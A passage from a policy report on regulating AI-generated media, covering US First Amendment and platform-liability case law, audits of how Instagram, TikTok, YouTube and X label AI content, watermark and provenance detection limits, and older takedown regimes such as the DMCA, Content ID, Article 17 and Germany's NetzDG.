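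Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, had brought the related case. In February 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend the law for Franson because she had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). X filed an amended complaint, and in September 2026 the state asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

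Minnesota's law remains in force, but Provinzino's reasoning implies that an ordinary host rarely breaks it. A legislature can protect a deepfake law from hosts' lawsuits by requiring proof of intent, but such a law does little to make hosts act.

### *Moody* and compelled disclosure

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The majority compared a social network's main feed to an edited publication and treated choosing and ordering its posts as protected expression. Deciding whether to put a notice on someone's post looks like the same kind of choice, so platforms can cite *Moody* against a duty to label posts.

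The Court also made it harder to strike down a whole statute before anyone enforces it. A challenger must set out everything the law covers and show that the unconstitutional applications outweigh the rest. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), NetChoice failed to do this in March 2026 and so could not block California's design code for children's services as a whole. In Florida, Judge Robert Hinkle again found that moderation deserves protection, but the law he first blocked in 2021 is still headed for trial, as Masnick reported in June 2026.

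This helps AB 853, which covers search engines, file-sharing services and mass messaging as well as social networks. A file-sharing service expresses very little through its list of files, so an argument built on feeds may not defeat the law for every company. Trade associations may also struggle to sue for their members, since Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* explains that in September 2025 the appeals court wanted evidence about each company's feed before deciding whether it was expressive. Mendez, however, saw no need to weigh AB 2839's applications against each other, reasoning that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time it applies.

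States can also cite *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, under which courts are lenient when a state requires a business to add "purely factual and uncontroversial" information to its commercial speech. Colorado tried to rely on this when it ordered social networks to show warnings to minors. The court refused to apply the lenient test, and the law failed strict scrutiny, according to Goldman (2025) in *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional*. The judge regarded the warnings as opinions on a question still under debate and also cited *Moody*, according to *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute.

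In May 2026 California joined 18 attorneys general in defending Colorado's warnings as fact-based product notices (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado*, 2026). Colorado has since dropped its appeal, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026) by WLF, a legal foundation that opposed the law, so the appeals court will not decide the question in that case. NetChoice has also sued over a Minnesota law that requires mental health warnings for users of all ages (Grande, *Tech Group Aims To Halt Minn. Social Media Warning Mandate*, 2026).

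A notice that a file carries a signed record from a named generator is much more factual than a warning about mental health, and anyone can check it. But *Zauderer* concerns what a business states about its own goods, and a user's clip of the mayor is not the platform's advertisement. AI developers are easier to regulate on this point. A court refused to block a California law that makes them disclose what is in their training data, and xAI's appeal was pending in July 2026, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

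California could instead argue that AB 853 regulates a site's interface, whatever a post is about. In the case that led to the September 2025 ruling, the trial court accepted similar reasoning for a California rule on how services show "like" counts to minors. It found that the rule was not based on content and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny, a more forgiving test, Crowell & Moring reports. The appeals court reversed on that point, holding that the rule was based on content and failed strict scrutiny. AB 853 could meet the same objection, because its notices also convey a particular kind of information.

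Hosts may also have to choose between defences. If a label is the host's own speech, Section 230 protects it less but the First Amendment should protect it more. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes this trade-off and warns that courts may not follow it, citing an August 2026 order that left California's limits on addictive feeds in force.

Under these precedents, a rule requiring platforms to show existing AI marks might survive a First Amendment challenge. A rule requiring them to label a clip as "suspected" AI content, as China's does, would probably fail in an American court, because the state would be making platforms express an uncertain judgement about someone else's speech.

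### Objections to the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives hosts 48 hours to remove reported intimate images. Because it is a federal law, it does not conflict with federal law as AB 2655 did. Critics object on First Amendment grounds and because of how they expect hosts to behave. In February 2025 CDT led a coalition, including EFF, that asked the Senate to amend the bill, though both groups supported its aim of helping victims.

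Critics complained mainly about false reports. The Act does not penalize people who knowingly send them, although American copyright law does, and it gives the uploader no right to contest a removal. The criminal ban exempts matters of public concern but the removal duty does not, so a politician who had sent explicit pictures to an employee could demand that a forum delete them from a discussion of the scandal. Critics also expected small sites to rely on crude filters, and warned that the Act does not clearly exempt encrypted messaging services, which cannot see what their users send.

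Other critics feared selective enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission. Donald Trump added to this concern in March 2025 when he told Congress he would use the law for himself. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an organisation for victims of image abuse, welcomed the criminal ban but thought the removal provisions were open to misuse and could leave victims worse off.

The Act's sponsors, Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, stressed how quickly these images spread and how little power victims had. Cruz often cited Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose fake nude pictures stayed on Snapchat for months, until his office intervened. Defenders add that the law covers a narrow category of images, that the person depicted can recognise them at once, and that each request needs a signature and a statement of good faith. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld criminal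 bans on sharing real intimate images without consent. Those rulings support the Act's criminal ban more directly than its removal requirement.

In the hypothetical model, the objection that the Act makes hosts remove too much is stronger for valuable posts than for typical ones. With a penalty of 50,000 dollars and a gain of 1 cent, a host will remove any post with more than a one in 5 million chance of being unlawful, so it will grant practically every report in the proper form. If an unlawful post also does 50,000 dollars of harm to a real victim, and the typical reported post is worth 1 dollar to society, the right threshold is one in 50,000, and granting nearly every plausible report is correct. The loss is serious when the post is worth much more. For a piece of journalism worth 1,000 dollars, the right threshold is 2%, but the host still deletes it at one in 5 million.

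The critics' amendments fit that problem. A penalty for knowingly false reports would fall on the sender, and an exception for matters of public concern would protect the most valuable posts, though a host would need time to apply it. A right of reply for uploaders is harder, because defenders can fairly object that a victim should not have to argue with an abuser, or reveal an address, to keep an image offline. Congress could let the uploader appeal only after the removal, and keep the image down and the victim's details hidden until someone independent of both parties has decided.

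## How much AI content platforms can detect and label

The trade associations that opposed California's bills argued that the technology for labelling posts at scale was not ready. Researchers and journalists have since tested large platforms by uploading files they knew to be AI-made and by checking posts already in circulation. These tests show what platforms do, which may be much less than they could do, because a company may have software that reads a mark and still not show viewers a label.

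### The methods that platforms describe

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the policies of 40 popular platforms, collected between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds explicitly covered AI content, but only a minority explained how they identified it. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have since published some details.

Meta labels content made with its own AI tools, as well as files that carry industry-standard signals of AI use. Meta notes that a file may carry such a signal even if a photo editor used AI only to change the picture's size or colour. A platform can therefore read the signal correctly and still put an AI label on a nearly untouched photo.

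TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) lists uploaders' labels, the company's own detection models, C2PA data and an invisible watermark that only TikTok can read as ways to identify AI-generated content. TikTok planned to add the watermark to videos made with its tools and to uploads with C2PA data, so that it could still recognise them after the metadata was lost.

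YouTube began using "internal signals" to label videos in May 2026. It did not specify its technical methods, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. X does not name any detection method.

All four platforms let uploaders declare AI use. X does not require a declaration, and Instagram requires one for realistic video and audio but not for still images.

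### Seventeen files on four platforms

The broadest recent test is *Drowning in AI Slop*, a September 2026 audit by Bram Rijsbosch of Maastricht University and colleagues. They asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one, which left 17 files, 15 of them with machine-readable marks. On 21 September the team posted the files publicly from an empty account and checked for automatic labels 24 hours later. YouTube accepted only the eight videos, and uploads across all platforms totaled 59.

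The platforms labelled 36 of the 59, or 61%. The right-hand column below is counted from the audit's file-by-file results and covers only the 11 files with a verifiable C2PA record, which matter most for a law like California's.

| Platform | All uploads labelled | Uploads with a verifiable C2PA record labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 11 of 11 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3 of 5 |
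| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 7 of 11 |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 7 of 11 |
| **Total** | **36 of 59 (61%)** | **28 of 38 (74%)** |

Instagram recognised every file with a verifiable record. TikTok says it reads C2PA data but missed both OpenAI files and an image from the AI generator Runway. X missed every file from Adobe and the video editor CapCut.

Of the 17 files, 16 were labelled by at least one platform, the exception being a still image from Kling AI. Most failures therefore involved a file that a competitor had recognised, which is strong evidence against the claim that the industry cannot read existing marks. This result does not show that one company could match the best result on every file. The test also did not measure how often platforms mistakenly label real footage as AI-generated, because the team uploaded no real footage.

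The team also downloaded the posts where it could, to see which marks had survived. Most were missing, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote a record of its own label into the downloaded file. If someone saved the mayor clip from Instagram and posted it elsewhere, the next platform would probably not receive the C2PA record that had triggered the clip's label.

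In 2025, the *Washington Post* posted an AI-made video on eight platforms. None kept the C2PA data, according to a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to open.

The September test was small. It used one simple prompt and one new account, and a platform might treat an established account differently.

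### Deepfakes already in circulation

To see what happens outside a test, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from the four platforms in late August 2026 by searching for 15 words related to public risks, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake". They drew a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform, and three of the researchers coded them using the European Commission's July 2026 definition of a deepfake.

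Of the 500 posts in the sample, 177 were judged to be partly or wholly generated or manipulated, and 75 of these to be deepfakes. Of the 43 deepfakes from the risk-related searches, 14 (33%) had an AI label. This count appears to include labels that uploaders had switched on. The median deepfake in the sample had 160,000 views.

With only 43 cases, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The coders also counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they coded as unclear or as showing no signs of AI had an AI label on the platform, so the platform or the uploader apparently had information that the expert coders did not.

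The researchers could not see why a label was missing. The uploader may have removed the mark, the tool may never have added one, or the platform may have ignored it. Labels were more common on deepfakes found through the AI-related searches, perhaps because people who write "deepfake" in a caption are less likely to hide a file's origin. The 33% figure also leaves out posts that platforms had removed before the researchers searched.

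### What has improved since 2025

In an earlier upload test, in October 2025, reporters at the online publication Indicator published 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own tools.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

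Instagram went from worst in the earlier test to best in the September 2026 test. The two tests used different files, but the change holds for files from Google, Meta and OpenAI alone. In September, Instagram labelled all five of these files, TikTok labelled three, and YouTube labelled one of the two videos it received.

AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, studied TikTok and Instagram in June 2025. Stanusch and colleagues found that uploaders had added all but one of the labels on TikTok. On Instagram, only 3 of 13 AI posts had a label.

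Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos. 55% of the posts had no label or disclosure, and TikTok itself had labelled only 1.38%. A year later, uploaders had applied only 37% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on TikTok, and 42% of those on Instagram. The samples differ, but the change is too large to come from sampling alone.

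Progress has been slower in politics. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections* identified 51 AI-generated images in French parties' 2024 campaigns, none of which the parties or the platforms had labelled. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) reports that most of the parties' AI content in the municipal elections two years later still had no label, even where it carried a SynthID watermark.

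The companies prefer to publish totals. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos by November 2025 and over 3 billion pieces of content by July 2026, according to C2PA (2026). Labelling at a very large scale is therefore feasible, but the share of AI content that TikTok catches is unknown because nobody knows how much there is.

### Why marked files went unlabelled

Several faults lie behind the missing labels, and a duty to read marks would fix only some of them.

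Platforms can miss a mark of AI origin because generators store it in different places. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for news media, analysed Indicator's March results. It found that Meta's generator recorded AI origin in an ordinary photo metadata field, while Google and OpenAI put it in a signed C2PA record. LinkedIn apparently read the signed record but not the ordinary field, and Instagram did the reverse. A legal duty that names both formats would solve this, but California's law names neither. The IPTC recommends that AI developers write the information in both places.

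Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest detected only OpenAI's records, which were simpler. Requiring platforms to support each new version by a deadline would fix this, but California's law sets no such deadline.

Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes used it only internally. The technology already works in such cases, so requiring platforms to display the data would fix the problem directly.

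**Marks outside the shared standards.** The files from Kling AI and HappyHorse, a video generator, carried a metadata field headed "AIGC", which is apparently the format that China's labelling rules require. X labelled none of these files, and Instagram labelled only the one from HappyHorse. An AI developer could comply with Chinese law and still produce files whose marks a Californian platform may not have to read.

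The two files from Luma, another generator, had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark. Only a rule requiring developers to add machine-readable marks can help with such files.

Indicator found that labelling depended partly on the device used for the upload. A phone or an app may rewrite a file before it reaches the platform's servers. A ban on stripping marks should cover changes made by the platform's own app, but the platform is not responsible for changes made by the phone's photo software.

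**Many AI labels are easy to miss.** Only 60% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram, and 82% on YouTube, were directly visible. The rest appeared only in the post's description. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) shows that almost nobody sees an AI notice placed behind a click. Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook users saw AI labels more than 380 billion times and clicked on or otherwise interacted with them about 26 million times, or roughly once in 14,600 views.

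### How well watermarks survive

Watermarks survived ordinary handling better than metadata did. In the September audit, SynthID and OpenAI's signals were often still detectable after the platforms processed the files, while most of the metadata was gone. AI Forensics could also detect SynthID in material that French parties had already posted.

Access to detectors is the harder problem. EBU Spotlight reports that Meta and TikTok have recently introduced their own detectors, following Google. A platform may have to check a clip with each company's tool.

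These tools also make mistakes. In August 2026 Indicator ran 243 tests on the detection tools that new laws require AI developers to offer. Seven developers appeared to have no public tool, and only one of the others had a tool that recognised every image made by the company's own generator. A platform that relied on such tools would repeat their errors, so a law that requires hosts to read watermarks also needs a standard for the detectors.

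None of these tests measured deliberate attacks. According to The Decoder, a 2026 report by Microsoft researchers covers where signed provenance data, watermarks and fingerprints each fall short, as well as attacks that make real footage look synthetic or synthetic footage look real. A platform can therefore treat a watermark as good evidence about ordinary users' posts, but much weaker evidence about posts by someone determined to deceive.

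### Classifiers and unmarked content

Some platforms already seem to use more than machine-readable marks to detect AI content. YouTube labelled the Luma video and Instagram labelled the Luma image, although neither file had such a mark. The platforms may have used AI classifiers or recognised the visible watermark. The share of YouTube posts with an AI label also rose sharply for videos uploaded from July 2026, shortly after YouTube introduced its new system. But YouTube has not published error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the new labels are correct.

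There is a little evidence about TikTok's mistakes. In *Agentic AI Accounts*, Stanusch and colleagues found 293 AI posts with an internal marker that they interpreted as meaning "not AI-generated". They estimated that TikTok's detection was 95% accurate, which is hard to reconcile with their own count, since TikTok had put its AI label on only 347 posts in the same sample.

Text is the hardest medium to detect and label because copying and pasting it removes all metadata. Large AI developers began adding statistical watermarks to text when the EU's marking rules took effect, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026). Without a watermark, a platform has to rely on classifiers.

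The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial text detectors, as available in June 2026, using writing by 99 authors. The detectors caught nearly all AI text produced from simple prompts. They missed far more when the model was given five passages by an author to imitate, and they did worst on scientific writing. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing tools or manual editing, which may also help users avoid detection. The Decoder points out that a detector's low rate of false alarms on human writing does not show how much AI text it misses.

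The result is a reason to be cautious about accuracy figures from easy examples, though it does not transfer directly to video. Platforms face both careless users, whose content resembles what the simple prompts produce, and people trying to avoid a label.

The share of wrong labels also depends on how common AI content is. The table below, again with invented figures, uses the earlier example of a million uploads but assumes a weaker classifier. It still detects 90% of AI-made posts but wrongly flags 2% of other posts instead of 1%.

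| | 20% of posts are AI-made | 1% of posts are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made posts | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 180,000 | 9,000 |
| Other posts | 800,000 | 990,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 16,000 | 19,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 92% | 31% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. For 90% of the posts it flags to be AI-made when only 1% of all posts are, it would have to cut its false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1% without missing any more AI content.

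The share of AI content varies widely across platforms. Stanusch and colleagues found AI imagery in about a quarter of the top TikTok search results they studied in June 2025, and far less on Instagram. Tubefilter (2026) cites a finding by Kapwing, a video-editing company, that more than half of the posts TikTok recommended to new accounts were low-effort AI videos. A classifier that works well on TikTok's feed for new accounts could do badly on a service where people share family videos.

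Better marking by developers would also reduce the share of the classifier's flags that are right. Suppose that in the 20% case marks identify 150,000 of the 200,000 AI-made posts, and the platform runs its classifier only on the rest. Of the remaining 850,000 posts, 50,000 are AI-made. The classifier finds 45,000 of them and wrongly flags 16,000 other posts, so only 74% of its flags are right. The platform still labels more AI content than before, but a regulator who looked only at the classifier might conclude that the classifier had become worse.

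YouTube lets uploaders correct a label they think is wrong. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the label is permanent in a few cases, such as when someone used YouTube's own AI tools or when C2PA data identifies the video as fully AI-generated. Allowing corrections protects honest filmmakers from false alarms, but it also lets a hoaxer who has stripped out the C2PA data remove the label, so the classifier works mainly as a reminder to people who forgot to declare AI use. Requiring uploaders to provide evidence before removing a label would catch more hoaxers, but it would burden everyone the classifier had wrongly flagged.

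### What labels do to viewers

A correct label is useful only if it changes what viewers believe. Much of the research instead measures engagement (views, likes and shares). Tubefilter quotes two 2025 studies in which AI labels made little difference to engagement, and Stanusch and colleagues found no relevant link between a TikTok video's label and its reach. But Rijsbosch and colleagues cite 2026 research showing that engagement can fall when a post has an AI label. That would give uploaders a reason to hide AI use, and platforms that rely on uploaders to declare it would receive fewer declarations.

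Experiments on how labels affect belief have also had mixed results. Several of those reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that labels help people recognise AI content and can counter misinformation. Others found that labels do not undo the harm. Clark and Lewandowsky, for example, reported in 2026 that deepfake videos continued to influence people despite warnings. Labels can also reduce belief in true claims illustrated with AI.

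Some of the studies also found that labelling some posts made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label. This fits Senator Becker's concern that viewers assume unlabelled content is authentic.

In the audit, deepfakes made up 11% of the 400 posts from the risk-related searches. The platforms and uploaders had labelled a third of these deepfakes, but the rest still made up roughly 8% of the unlabelled posts. A missing label should therefore make a viewer only slightly less suspicious. Someone who took it as proof that a post was genuine would be wrong about one time in 12, and more often if the coders missed some convincing fakes.

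This supports higher labelling rates and honest wording. A platform could tell viewers when it has found no information about a file's origin, so that they don't take a missing label as approval. Experiments should test that wording before a law requires it.

### A test of what platforms can do

Existing audits are too small, and they leave out genuine footage. A regulator could settle much of the dispute by uploading four sets of files to each large platform:

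1. AI-made files with intact marks in every common format and version.
2. Copies of those files after ordinary handling, such as cropping, screen recording or a trip through another platform.
3. AI-made files without marks, including some from altered open models.
4. Genuine recordings, including compressed and filtered ones, with plenty of footage from protests, wars and disasters.

The set of genuine recordings would have to be large. If a platform wrongly labelled none of 3,000, the regulator could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below about 0.1%, the level needed in the 1% case above. The uploads should come from both new and established accounts and from different devices.

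The regulator would run the test twice. The first run would be unannounced and would measure what platforms do. The companies would know the date of the second run in advance and could switch on every system they have. They would have to use the same settings for all four sets, because otherwise a platform could get a perfect score on AI content by labelling everything. The difference between the two runs would show how much detection capacity the companies have but do not use.

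If platforms labelled nearly all the files with intact marks in the second run, that would disprove the claim that reading marks is infeasible. If they caught most of the unmarked files but also labelled 2% of the genuine ones, a general duty to detect AI content would produce many false labels wherever such content is rare. Results from the second set would show how much a ban on stripping marks could add.

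Outside researchers could repeat the test more easily if the platforms' official research interfaces included labels. Because the interfaces do not, Rijsbosch and colleagues had to scrape the labels from the platforms' websites and apps.

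## Platform liability for copyright, hate speech and sex trafficking

No law required the platforms in the labelling audits to label each AI-made file, so the audits cannot show how platforms behave when they are legally responsible for what users post. Older laws on copyright, hate speech, sex trafficking and child abuse images give some evidence, though researchers have studied some of them much more rigorously than others.

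### Copyright notices in the United States

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gives hosts a safe harbour from damages for their users' copyright infringement. To keep it, a host must close the accounts of repeat infringers and follow a notice-and-takedown procedure, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains:

1. The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the infringing copy, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
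2. The host promptly removes the copy and tells the uploader.
3. The uploader may send a counter-notice, which must include a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court.
4. The host forwards the counter-notice to the copyright owner, who can sue the uploader.
5. If the owner does not sue, the host restores the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice.

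Suppose a film studio complains about a video review that includes 20 seconds of its film. The review may be fair use, the American exception to copyright for purposes such as criticism. If the host keeps the review up and a court finds that it infringes, the host can owe up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. If the host removes a lawful review, the reviewer can rarely win a case against it, and many terms of service exclude such claims. The studio is liable only if it knowingly misrepresented the facts, and then only for provable damage.

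The removal model described earlier predicts that hosts in this position will comply with almost every notice, and the largest ones do. According to Karaganis and Urban (2015), Google took down 97.5% of the material that notices asked it to remove, and almost no notice received a substantive examination. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) confidentially surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen hosts and notice senders. Most hosts removed material even when they were unsure about the claim, and four removed everything they received a notice about. One host with a careful review board described each refusal as "betting the company".

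However, most of the hosts in the study received few notices and still had people read them. Some that depended on a loyal community asked senders to withdraw doubtful notices, and a few refused to comply with them. A host's wish to keep its users can therefore offset some of its fear of liability, although this evidence comes from the companies' own accounts of their conduct.

Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017), in *Takedown in two worlds*, also checked random samples of notices by hand. The main sample had 1,827 requests, nearly all to Google's web search, drawn from more than 108 million sent over six months. In 4.2% of the sample, the material was not the work the sender claimed to own. At that rate, the full set would have contained about 4.5 million such requests. Counting vague descriptions, possible fair use and other faults, they put the share of doubtful notices at 31%.

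The 4.2% figure is more reliable, because a vague notice can still point to a pirated film. About two-thirds of the requests concerned torrent or file-search sites, where most copies probably were infringing. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objected that the sample was mainly notices to Google and so could not represent all notices. That is a fair criticism of headlines that generalised the result. Google helped to fund the research but did not see the results before publication.

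In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, 70% were doubtful. One person sent 53% of the requests, all probably invalid, and about 36% of the rest were doubtful. These notices mostly came from individuals and small businesses, and they targeted blogs, personal websites and social media more often than the automated notices did. Some senders used copyright to settle disputes about privacy or defamation. A host that had to act on reports from the public about AI-made content would probably receive similar complaints, because people would have other reasons for wanting a post removed.

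Counter-notices protected few uploaders. Only one of the companies interviewed received more than a handful a year. Hosts said users found the notices too threatening to answer, and one reported that abusive ex-husbands had allegedly filed complaints to obtain their former wives' addresses. The waiting period also made the remedy too slow for urgent speech. YouTube removed several of John McCain's campaign advertisements in October 2008, when even a successful counter-notice could have taken much of the time left before the election. Meanwhile, some pirate sites in Russia and Ukraine sent false counter-notices because they knew nobody would sue them there.

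According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals requested through YouTube's public form, or about 267,000. YouTube's reviewers thought that more than 6% of the requests made through the form were probably false claims of ownership. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google's search engine received over 5 billion removal requests in 2025, many for pages that Google had never indexed. Sending a notice costs almost nothing, so automated senders have little reason to check it first.

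### Content ID and the quality of its records

YouTube launched Content ID in 2007, the year Viacom sued it for $1 billion. The system is voluntary, because Section 512 does not require a host to search for infringement, but YouTube built it under legal pressure. Rights holders upload reference files, and software compares every new video with them. When it finds a match, YouTube blocks the video, tracks its audience or sends its advertising revenue to the rights holder, depending on what the rights holder chose.

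In 2025 YouTube's Content ID system made 2.5 billion claims, 14% more than in 2024, and accounted for over 99% of copyright actions on the platform. Only 7,626 rights holders had access to it. In more than 90% of cases they chose to take the video's revenue and leave it up. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims (0.51%) and won 67% of these disputes, reversing about 8.7 million claims. Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time.

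The low dispute rate might mean that nearly all claims are correct, or that most people do not bother to contest a wrong one. Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) tested the system by uploading thousands of private videos with blank screens and music whose legal status they knew, then recording which ones received claims. Their paper, *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, is a preliminary draft, and its figures may change.

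| Music in the test videos | Videos | Share claimed | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial recordings under copyright | 4,000 | 54.7% | Be able to claim all of them |
| Classical works out of copyright, in freely licensed recordings | 790 | 45.4% | Claim none |

When Content ID claimed a commercial recording, it named the right work 97.9% of the time. With classical music, it usually recognised the composition but always attributed the performance to someone else's recording. Most errors came from the information stored about the matched works. For example, YouTube does not ask rights holders when their copyright expires, so a claim can continue after that date. Gaps in the reference files also left many protected songs unclaimed. Content ID flagged about 90% of the songs from major labels and roughly half of the others, although some smaller labels may have chosen not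 to take part.

The design is strong because the researchers knew the correct answer for each file. But the 45.4% is not the share of all claims that are wrong, because classical music is an especially hard case and a small part of what people upload. The test videos also date from late 2023.

Provenance data has the same weakness, because a record can have a valid signature and still be false. A law that requires hosts to show existing marks therefore needs a way to correct records and a test of whether the software reads them properly.

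### Article 17 in the European Union

Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a content-sharing service itself performs a legally protected act when it gives the public access to a copyrighted work that a user uploaded, according to a Commission working paper published by the Council of the European Union. The service needs permission for that act. Without it, the service is liable unless it made its best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out works that rights holders had identified, and acted quickly on notices. It must also try to stop removed works from returning. Small services in their first three years have lighter duties.

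In practice, the best-efforts rule pushes large services towards filters like Content ID, which cannot recognise a parody. The directive therefore forbids services to block lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism and parody, and requires human review of complaints. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Polish challenge to Article 17, partly because of these safeguards. The court held that services cannot be required to block material if they would have to assess independently whether it was unlawful.

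National laws have done little to put that principle into practice. COMMUNIA's *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2026) found that most member states only repeated the ban on blocking lawful uploads and left the balancing to platforms and courts. Germany is one of the few with a more detailed rule. Its law presumes that certain short extracts are lawful, such as up to 15 seconds of a film within a longer original video, and bars automated filters from blocking them while a dispute is open. COMMUNIA campaigns for wider access to culture, but readers can check its finding against the text of the laws.

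Nobody has measured how much lawful material platforms have removed because of Article 17. Its benefits are uncertain too. Because neither platforms nor rights holders' organisations had said otherwise, Wolters Kluwer's *Article 17* inferred that the provision had probably done little for creators' incomes. This is weak evidence, since companies often keep such figures private. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* asked for evidence on how the directive had worked.

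The German approach is more useful for AI labelling. A rule against mislabelling genuine footage would leave hosts to decide what counts as genuine. A more specific rule could state that subtitles, noise reduction or a short generated background do not justify an automatic AI label, and software could apply at least part of it using the editing history in a signed record.

### *Cox v. Sony*

In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) weakened the copyright liability that section 512 protects online services from. Cox sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices about subscribers' infringement. Cox warned and suspended subscribers but terminated only 32 for infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for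 not paying their bills. A jury had awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion.

The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement, or that the service has no substantial lawful use. A provider is not liable merely for continuing to serve particular customers it knows are infringing.

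Sony had argued that this would make the safe harbour pointless, because providers would need no protection. The Court answered that section 512 creates a defence and does not itself make anyone liable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had limited liability unnecessarily. The Congressional Research Service (2026) expects the ruling to make it harder for copyright owners to sue online platforms and AI companies over their users' infringement.

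Hosts still have reasons to answer notices. The Court did not decide when a company is liable for profiting directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to supervise. A video site that sells advertising and can delete any video is more exposed to that claim than an internet access provider. But an American host now has less to lose by refusing a doubtful notice or ignoring a good one.

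The decision also shows the limits of using safe harbours to regulate AI content. A safe harbour gives a host a reason to comply only if the host would otherwise face liability, so attaching conditions to it, as Chesney and Citron proposed, does little for the labelling of lawful content. California's law for large platforms avoids this problem by imposing the duty directly and setting its own penalty.

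### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied in full from January 2018 to social networks with more than 2 million registered users in the country. After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts and generally seven days to deal with less obvious cases. The Act listed existing speech offences, such as incitement to hatred, and created no new ones. Fines could reach €50 million for systemic failures to delete illegal content (Counter Extremism Project, *Germany's NetzDG*, 2019). The Act originally set no fine for deleting lawful posts.

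The networks' first reports showed that they rejected most complaints, although critics had predicted mass deletion. Facebook removed or blocked 362 of the 1,704 items that people reported through its NetzDG form in the first half of 2018, about 21%, and Twitter acted on about 11% of the items reported to it. These rates are far below the 97.5% for copyright notices to Google. One likely reason is that a network risked a fine only for repeated failures, not for a single wrong refusal. The critics had seemed right in the first days of January 2018, when Twitter blocked the account of the satirical magazine *Titanic* after it parodied a far-right politician.

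The low removal rates do not rule out excessive deletion of lawful posts. Facebook's figure covers only reports made through a form that few people used. It excludes posts that Facebook deleted under its own community rules after an ordinary report, and a cautious company could delete more lawful posts by making those rules stricter.

*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) provides the best evidence on the Act's effects. After the Act, posts became less hateful and content about refugees became less inflammatory. People used the moderated platforms more, so deletions do not appear to have driven them away. Anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for each standard deviation increase in an area's exposure to far-right social media. This comparison between areas is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, because a nationwide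 change such as fewer refugees arriving would not by itself explain the difference. The Act also reduced hateful tweets about migration in Germany, even though Twitter's own rules applied equally in Austria.

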